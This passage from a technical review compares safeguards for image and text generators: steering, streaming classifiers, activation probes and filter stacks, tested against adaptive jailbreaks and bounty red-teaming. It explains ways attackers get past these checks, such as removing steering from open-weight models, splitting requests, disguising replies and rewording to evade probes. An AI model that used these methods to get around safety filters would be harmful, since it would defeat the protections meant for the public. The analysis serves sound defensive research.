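| SP-Guard | Images flagged, averaged over four classifiers | 38% | 28% |
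| Detect-and-Guide | Exposed body parts | 48% | 78% |
| DTVI | Images that a vision-language model judged harmful | 43% | 98% |
| SLD with Decoupled Safety Control | Successful attacks | 8% | 82% |

The estimated effect of SLD ranges from 8% to 48%, although all the prompts come from the same source. Some of this variation comes from different SLD settings and different selections of prompts, but the choice of what to count probably matters too. Comparisons within a row are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between rows, and the last column doesn't show that DTVI is better than Detect-and-Guide.

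Even within a row, the inventors of the newer method ran the test. SAFREE is the exception because it has an outside check, the retest in *Decoupled Safety Control*. The retest found a 38% reduction on these prompts, almost the same as Yoon and colleagues had reported, but on Ring-A-Bell it found an attack success rate of 28% instead of 11%. The attack prompts in all these tests also came mostly from public collections rather than from adaptive attacks on the method being tested.

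Image quality scores are also hard to compare across papers. Most of the papers report FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically. Schramowski and colleagues compared SLD's images with real photographs, whereas both Yoon and colleagues and Tan and colleagues compared theirs with images from the unsteered generator.

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that FID can also miss damage to a model. They studied safeguards that retrain the text encoder. One had a slightly better FID than the original model, but its TIFA score was 6.2% lower overall and 13% lower on prompts about food, and it got details such as colours and numbers of objects wrong. FID may also miss damage caused by steering. In the first user study of SLD, people rated at least 59% of its pictures as good as the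 originals or better. Schramowski and colleagues took this to mean that users slightly preferred SLD, but the figure includes ties. When Yoon and colleagues later ran TIFA, SLD's maximum setting lowered the score by eight percentage points.

### Steering compared with blocking

When a safeguard mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, altering the image is often better than refusing to make it. Someone who asks for a Renaissance painting and gets one with more clothing on the figures may be satisfied, or at least have something to work with.

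However, the damage from steering can affect many more harmless requests. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% refuses one harmless request in 20 and leaves the other 19 images unchanged, whereas DTVI changes all 20. A service for professional artists might well prefer occasional refusals, especially if users could appeal. Methods that steer only after detecting harmful content, such as Detect-and-Guide, avoid most of this damage but depend on their detector, as blocking does.

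Users who aren't told about the steering may think the generator is bad at following instructions. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to state which content it suppresses, partly because the same technique could be used for censorship. An operator could also label each picture that the safeguard substantially changed.

The main weakness of steering on harmful requests is that it may remove only some of the harm. Schramowski and colleagues report that SLD's weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and that the medium setting may put a nude figure in a bikini. The bikini picture would pass a nudity detector, but if it shows a real person who never agreed to it, it may still be humiliating. Blocking is safer when even a toned-down version would do harm, because it leaves no picture.

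A system could combine the two responses by steering borderline requests and blocking those with high scores. SP-Guard's estimate of how harmful a prompt is would be a natural starting point.

### Removing steering from open-weight models

SLD, SAFREE, Detect-and-Guide and DTVI all run in the program that operates the generator and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can run it with a program that omits the steering. Doing so requires no retraining or skill in attacking models.

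People had already done much the same with Stable Diffusion's image checker. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues tested Lexica, a site that had recently begun to offer image generation, with prompts whose images the checker withholds. The site returned the images, apparently without restriction. The researchers also warn that someone could reverse SLD's guidance so that it favours harmful content.

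Steering can therefore restrain a determined attacker only when an operator runs the generator on its own servers. On a personal computer, it protects people who choose to keep it on, such as those who don't want an innocent prompt to produce nudity.

### Steering with other safeguards switched on

The papers on SLD, SAFREE, Detect-and-Guide and DTVI report no tests that included a separate prompt or output filter. Schramowski and colleagues recommend adding Stable Diffusion's image checker to SLD for sensitive uses, such as services for children, but didn't test the two together. They found that SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images from its training data.

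The closest test comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who combined SLD with their own system, Disciplined Diffusion. Their system is in effect a prompt filter linked to an output filter that edits images instead of blocking them, and it doesn't steer the denoising steps. A classifier first checks the prompt's embedding. If it flags the prompt, the generator makes a complete picture but doesn't show it to the user. The system then adds noise to one patch of the picture's latent at a time and measures how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to known harmful prompts. It blurs the patches that reduce the similarity most and returns the result.

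The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on disguised sexual prompts and measured the reduction in exposed body parts. They also used the CLIP score to measure how well images made from harmless prompts matched those prompts. A higher score means a closer match, and the model scored 24.56 without any safeguard.

| SLD setting | Nudity removed, SLD alone | Nudity removed, SLD with Disciplined Diffusion | CLIP score on harmless prompts, combined |
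|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 99.5% | 24.45 |
| Weak | 14.1% | 94.8% | 24.36 |
| Medium | 30.6% | 95.7% | 23.64 |
| Strong | 58.8% | 96.3% | 23.63 |
| Maximum | 81.8% | 98.2% | 23.47 |

Stable Diffusion's image checker alone removed 71.2%. Combining Disciplined Diffusion with a generator retrained to forget nudity raised the share removed from 84.2% to 95.8%.

Adding Disciplined Diffusion helped SLD at every setting. But adding SLD to Disciplined Diffusion appears to have weakened protection slightly and made harmless pictures match their prompts less closely. SLD's steering might weaken protection by making the remaining nudity harder for Disciplined Diffusion to find.

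Other results in the same paper make this conclusion unreliable. In a test of the system's components, the complete system removed 92.8% of nudity, rather than 99.5%, on what appear to be the same prompts. Compared with 92.8%, every setting of SLD improved the result. The paper also reports that the prompt classifier flagged about 99% of such prompts, but that blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity. Both could be true only if the few prompts it missed produced about a quarter of all the nudity. Some of the example pictures also show originally nude figures fully clothed, which blurring can't do.

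An adequate test would count the cases that both a steering method and an independent filter miss. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar design for language models that write by denoising, and reports results for existing defences with and without its steering method. Image researchers already have the prompts, filters and steering code to do the same.

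## Text generators: checks during writing, tested by human attackers

Most of the image tests used attack prompts from public collections, usually tuned to some other defence. The evidence for text generators is better in this respect because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid people to attack its safeguards for thousands of hours and has published how often they succeeded. It has also tested a probe that reads activations and a classifier that reads only text, separately and together. None of the image papers compared an internal detector with an ordinary filter in this way.

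### Scoring an unfinished reply

A streaming classifier is harder to train than an output filter. Developers usually have one label for a whole conversation, but the classifier has to give a score after each token or batch of tokens. If a harmful reply opens with two harmless sentences, the "harmful" label is wrong for those sentences.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, handle this by training the classifier to make a forecast. At each token, their streaming classifier, which is a fine-tuned language model, predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

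$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ of the $T$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, is a penalty that grows as $p_t$ moves away from $y$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and including it with weight $\lambda$ helps prevent overfitting.

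At the start of training, $p_t$ is the score at token $t$. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually becomes the highest score up to that token. This matches how the system works in use, where generation stops once a score passes the threshold and a later low score can't reverse that.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, instead look for the token where a reply turns harmful. They cut off each harmful training reply at successive tokens and have several language models continue each shortened version. A token counts as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and another model judges the text so far to be already unsafe. The second condition is needed because models sometimes continue a harmless opening with harmful text. They label every token from the turning point onwards as harmful. In use, the classifier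 has to flag two tokens in a row before the system acts, which prevents some false alarms.

To test the classifier's timing, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well on 569 outputs that also included the model's written-out reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

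Streaming slightly reduces accuracy. On English replies, the medium-sized streaming classifier had an average F1 score of 81.8, compared with 83.7 for a classifier of the same size that runs only on complete replies. A streaming classifier that reads only text is therefore best seen as an output filter that can act sooner. It lets a service show text as the model writes it, but there is no reason to expect it to catch more than a good output filter would.

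A streaming classifier can also trigger steering. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues connected theirs to a system that holds back 40 tokens, rewinds when the classifier flags something and prompts the model to continue more safely. With a small Qwen model, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The user waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. They report no tests by human attackers and warn that targeted attacks may get past the classifier.

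### The 2025 system and its two filters

Sharma and colleagues combined their streaming classifier with a prompt filter. The system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model produce examples of each. They train both the filter and the classifier on these examples and on translated, reworded and disguised versions.

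The researchers then invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. They focused on these attacks because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a strategy that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

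One report of an apparently successful attack resulted from a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. A safeguard that works during generation depends on the surrounding software to stop the text promptly.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a week-long public demonstration run by Anthropic. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer counted, which makes an attacker's work much easier.

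Sharma and colleagues also took a random tenth of the queries from the original programme and ran them with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Claude's own safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt filter and streaming classifier | 0.5% |

The streaming classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. This is direct evidence that a check during generation can add protection to a prompt filter. But these figures come from the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate. The paper also doesn't give the success rate with the streaming classifier and no prompt filter, so readers can't tell whether the two layers' misses were independent. An output filter that held back the whole reply would probably have stopped about as many attacks.

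### Judging the reply in the context of the request

Later testing found two kinds of attack that worked against this pair of filters. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless. In the other, the model disguises its reply so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. The streaming classifier checks the reply without access to the prompt, and the prompt filter has no access to the reply.

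These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies had found similar weaknesses in earlier versions. They developed universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to redesign the system. The testers had detailed documentation and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

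Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt, then uses the prompt as context to score the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. In the red-teaming described below, attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the older pair of filters. One layer with the whole conversation therefore seems to have worked better than two layers with half each. Llama Guard 4 also caught far more harmful images when it received the prompt too. Before adding another layer, an operator should probably check whether an existing one could use more of the available information.

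The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller text classifier that screened all traffic first and sent about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the obvious next step was a first stage that needed even less.

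### How the activation probe works

An activation probe can be that stage that needs less computation, because it uses activations the generator has already computed. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ takes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer at token $t$. This raw score, $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$, is a logit, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The score is positive when the probe rates harm as more likely than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 20,000 times as many.

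With only this formula, one odd token could cut off a harmless reply. The researchers therefore average the logits over a window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The window length $M$ is 16 tokens; much shorter or longer windows worked less well. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it each have −2. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit of −1.375 gives about 20%. In live use, the program keeps a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily, because this requires storing only one number.

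The training loss is also weighted:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The weighting prevents the probe from learning that harmless openings are suspicious. Suppose two training replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token counted equally, the probe would do best by scoring the shared paragraph at 50%.

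Suppose a harmful reply has averaged logits of −3, −2 and 3 at three points, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the value the researchers used. The weights are then 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%, so the probe gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, even though the whole reply is labelled harmful. In a harmless reply, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the tokens with the highest scores, which is appropriate because a single false alarm ends the reply. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further.

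Google DeepMind ran into a related problem with its probes for Gemini, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of these probes only on prompts, not on replies in progress. Some prompts were close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request somewhere in a large amount of harmless code.

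A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these long attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens made the opposite error, flagging 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

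### Probe alone, classifier alone and both

Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. One text classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and another was about a third the size. The researchers set each detector and combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that no combination could score better just by refusing more.

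The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was better than the smaller text classifier and almost as good as the Haiku one. Taking a weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's logits gave the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, although it took about a third more computation. So the improvement from adding the probe was not just due to having a second detector.

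The scores support the same conclusion. The probe's ranking of the attack attempts agreed less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. This is notable because the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier, which could have taught it to miss the same attacks.

This is the best evidence so far that reading a generator's internal state adds something to reading its text, but it leaves some questions open:

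- A low correlation between scores isn't the same as a low rate of joint misses. The paper doesn't report how many attacks both detectors missed when used separately.
- The researchers chose the weights of each combination on the test data. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.
- The attacks probably came mostly from people trying to get past text classifiers, as Anthropic's earlier systems used nothing else. That would make the probe look better by comparison. Attackers who had practised against the probe might have found weaknesses in it too.

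Kramár and colleagues, at another company, provide a partial check by comparing their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, disguised with published jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful, newly disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
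| Harmful, built up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless questions about security | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, while Flash did better on new disguises and long conversations. Kramár and colleagues combined them by accepting the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation. The error bars were wide, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the reduction in computation.

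They also caution that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even so, the results informed Google's decisions about the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

### The production system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the probe twice. The probe monitors every conversation, and when its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the conversation too. The system then decides on the basis of

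$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. With a threshold of 0, the system would block the reply, although the classifier alone would have let it through. The probe can therefore add protection as well as save computation. It can still cause misses, because the classifier never receives a conversation that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

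Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In shadow mode, a system normally scores conversations without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the conversations the probe sent on.

The table compares it with the three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

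| System | Model guarded | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Added computation (older pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter and streaming classifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
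| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier did. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, a drop of 87%. But the researchers' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

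An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. If one request in 1,000 concerned biology and the system refused a third of those, those refusals would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That model's safeguards may differ from those in the 2026 paper, but the size of the cut suggests that biology researchers had been getting many needless refusals.

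### How much the red-teaming shows

Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. By contrast, four attacks on the older pair and one on the exchange classifier had each obtained answers to all eight questions.

The counts are too small to rank the four systems. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while the older pair's rate would have produced between three and four. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the final one would still have done at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence is a little stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the older pair, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance 4% to 5% of the time.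 However, this calculation treats every attempt as independent, and one skilled attacker may find several related weaknesses. These counts give no sign that the final system is more robust than the two-stage version, although it clearly uses much less computation.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Better guidance should have made attacks easier to find, but lower rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged some people from submitting them. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

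The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little when comparing the first two systems, since the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. The argument is weaker for the final system because its probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so the same probe design might work better or worse on another model.

A bounty programme also attracts only some of the people who might attack a system. The programme found no attack on the two-stage version that got fully detailed answers to every question, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,700 hours of work on the final system produced no universal jailbreak, which is encouraging, but a well-equipped team might still find one.

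All these tests come from one company and cover a narrow set of weapons topics, where it is fairly clear what should be off limits. Results could be much worse for fraud or harassment, where the same text may be harmful or harmless depending on who uses it. Kramár and colleagues found cyber misuse difficult for a similar reason, since attackers and defenders ask very similar questions.

Focusing on universal jailbreaks leaves out narrower attacks, which can also have serious consequences. In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted US export controls. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and non-universal, and still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model (Willison, June 2026). The company then added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026), though techniques that aren't yet known are much harder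 to block.

Anthropic has since added a check that runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of the conversation it has just had. On Claude Fable 5, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is far too high for automatic refusals but workable for choosing which conversations to examine further. The researchers report that the ratings have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

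## Experiments that test the layers together

Two 2026 studies tested combinations of safeguards against attacks on a language model. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that five of their seven safeguards gave no measurable protection against their main attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reported that well-chosen combinations reduced successful attacks by 87% to 97% on average. Both results can be right because the attackers in the two studies had very different abilities. Neither study tested a detector that checks the reply as the model writes it, so they are better evidence about layers in general than about safeguards inside the generation process.

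### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. An automated search looked for fluent prompts that would make the model fulfil each of 100 harmful goals. The search ran separately against each safeguard and used knowledge of how that safeguard worked, making the attack adaptive. It tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal. They ran each search three times, so each attack success rate below comes from 300 attempts. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark's designers wrote as counterparts to the harmful goals.

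| Safeguard, used alone | How it works | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Safety instruction | Adds text that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations from an early layer | 75% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly check | Looks for odd text in the prompt | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 26% |
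| Likelihood filter | Flags prompts with a stretch of improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate language model classifies the prompt and the reply | 3% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference to the attacker. The two probes read the model's internal state only for the prompt, before the reply begins, so they act at the same point as a prompt filter.

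Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little, because it was hard to decide whether a reply was harmful. The automated grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second model classified most of those as harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have understated attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. One researcher labelled 618 replies without seeing the graders' decisions and called more of them harmful than the graders had, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

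### Three questions about a stack

People who recommend layers usually argue that different safeguards fail on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this could refer to three separate questions:

1. Can an attacker achieve the same harmful goals past each layer, using a new prompt for each one?
2. Does the same prompt get past two layers?
3. What can an attacker achieve against the whole stack?

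The two-layer formula concerns the second question, whereas separate attacks on each layer answer only the first.

The results for pairs of safeguards without the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, but this isn't strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. When the researchers ran the search repeatedly against Vicuna-7B with no safeguards, pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, none by more than 0.026, and estimates of the baseline itself varied by 0.094. Most of the correlation arose because some goals were easier to achieve than others, and adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of it. A designer therefore couldn't use these correlations to decide which safeguards to combine.

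To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the 800 final prompts from one round of searches through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, the token-anomaly check seven, and the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe none. The last two had a correlation of 1 because neither did anything, so with either one the user received Vicuna's ordinary reply every time. A correlation of 1 would normally mean that two layers share every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts through the unprotected model to catch this problem.

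For the third question, the search attacked whole stacks. The table's predicted rate is the share of goals that the attacker achieved against every member of the stack when each was tested separately.

| Stack | Attack success rate | Predicted from separate tests | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
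| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest member by about seven points, although the margins of error overlap. With all seven safeguards, seven of the 300 attempts succeeded, compared with nine for the guard model alone. That difference is far too small to show that the other six added anything.

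None of the four pairs included the guard model, so the study doesn't show how much a single probe adds to a strong filter, which is closer to the choice most operators face.

### The gap between predicted and measured protection

In all six stacks, the attacker succeeded more often than the separate tests predicted. The difference was tiny for the full stack, with seven successes in 300 attempts instead of the predicted five. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but there is a simpler explanation for the weakest pairs.

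The search depends partly on luck, so one run may fail at a goal that another run achieves. If two safeguards do nothing, testing them separately amounts to attacking the unprotected model twice. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the share of goals that both runs achieve is

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

This is almost exactly the predicted rate for the first three pairs in the table. The prediction had credited the safeguards with stopping attacks that failed by chance. Interactions may still matter in the six-layer stack, because two of the layers change how the model produces its reply. Either way, an operator who combines the results of separate tests will probably overestimate the protection.

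### False refusals in the assembled stack

The seven-layer stack refused 83% of the matched harmless prompts, while the guard model alone refused 26%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, the stack refused 398 and the guard model about 140. Adding six safeguards to the guard model thus reduced attack success by at most one point and made the system nearly useless for requests of this kind.

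Both sets contain prompts close to harmful subjects, so the stack would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic. To keep false refusals low, the researchers had set each safeguard that uses a threshold to block about 1% of general instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe still blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts, which shows that a false refusal rate measured on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another.

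### Why a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked none of the optimised prompts

The middle-layer probe detected plainly worded harmful requests well, with an AUROC of 0.93. At its chosen threshold, it caught 89 of the 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search optimised against it.

An attacker can look for prompts unlike those used to measure the AUROC. The optimised prompts scored 66 points lower on average than the plain requests for the same goals. The highest score among them was −10.5, and the probe blocked only scores above −5.2. Lowering the threshold enough to catch even that one prompt would have blocked still more harmless requests.

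As might be expected, the probe blocked none of the prompts that the search had optimised to get past it. It also blocked only 30 of the 700 prompts that the search had produced against other safeguards or the unprotected model. Fluent rewording was usually enough to get past this probe, even without optimising against it.

The early-layer probe had a more basic problem in that it had mostly learned to recognise topics or writing styles rather than harm. Its AUROC was only 0.64 for separating harmful from harmless prompts, but 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless text.

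### A different model and a different attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model that refuses far more readily. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 15% of the time. With all seven safeguards, it failed in all 300 attempts, but the guard model alone reduced the rate to about 1%. With the other six safeguards, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the safety instruction alone. The expected rate for those six, based on separate tests, was 1.3%. Llama-2 also wrongly refused half of the matched harmless prompts without safeguards, and the seven-layer stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

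The middle-layer probe added almost no protection on Llama-2, although its block rate made it look much better there. It blocked 514 of the 800 prompts used to compare safeguards, but nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. Studies that report only how many attack prompts a detector flags, as several of the image studies do, may overstate its protection for the same reason.

The second attacker was a language model that read each reply and reworded its request. It tried a median of 24 candidates per goal, a thirtieth as many as the first attacker, and succeeded 22% of the time against unprotected Vicuna-7B. The guard model, the most effective safeguard in the main experiment, reduced this only to 19%, although it had held the first attacker to 3%.

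These results are a reason not to rely on one strong filter, but they also give some support for layers. The safety instruction was useless against the first attacker and held the second to 7%. If the guard model and the instruction together worked at least as well against each attacker as the better of the two alone, they would hold both attackers to 7% or less. This is a guess, because Alotaibi and Ahmed report the second attacker's results only for each safeguard alone. An attacker who combined the two attack methods might also do better than either attacker did.

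### CASCADE: 19 attacks and 15 defences

Luo and Han looked for combinations of safeguards that an operator could install without access to a model's weights. They considered prompt filters, changes to the prompt such as safety reminders, and output filters. Their framework, CASCADE, leaves out safeguards that read or steer the model during generation.

They narrowed the possibilities in four steps:

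1. They ran 19 published attacks on six unprotected models and chose five effective ones to represent different types.
2. They measured how much each defence, and each combination of similar defences, reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests. They dropped the worst.
3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5.
4. They combined the best defences of different types and tested them in the same way.

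Each attack had a fixed limit of 5 to 80 attempts per goal, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt succeeded. This is a stricter test than the average success rate per attempt. Luo and Han then calculated the percentage reduction for each attack and averaged those percentages.

They recommend one set-up for security, one for answer quality and one for systems with little memory. In the table, answer quality is the relative change in how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model. The "worst case" column gives the highest success rate any of the five attacks still achieved on either model.

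| Priority | Safeguards | Average reduction in attack success | Worst case | Answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | 7% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two prompt filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 20% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
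| Memory | Two prompt filters | 86.7% | 57% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The smallest set-up reduced answer quality the most, probably because one of its prompt filters refused many ordinary requests. Its average also hides a large difference between attacks. It almost completely stopped three of them, but an attack in which a language model rewords the request still achieved 57% of the goals on GPT-3.5.

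There may also be an error in the figures for the answer-quality set-up. One attack achieved 3% of goals against it, although the set-up's two prompt filters alone had stopped that attack completely. Adding output filters shouldn't let anything through, because they can only refuse more. The 94.6% figure is therefore less certain than the others.

The results for smaller combinations are clear evidence that combining ordinary filters can help. Two prompt filters reduced attack success by 54% and 70% alone and by 82% together. Two output filters reduced it by 67% and 71% alone and by 84% together. Adding a safety reminder to the two prompt filters raised their combined reduction to 85.6%, and adding three output filters raised it to 97.4%. On Vicuna-7B, those output filters reduced the rewording attack's success rate from 42% to 5%. A weak output filter, which reduced attack success by only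 16% alone, added less than one percentage point to the reduction from a stronger pair.

### The check on newer models

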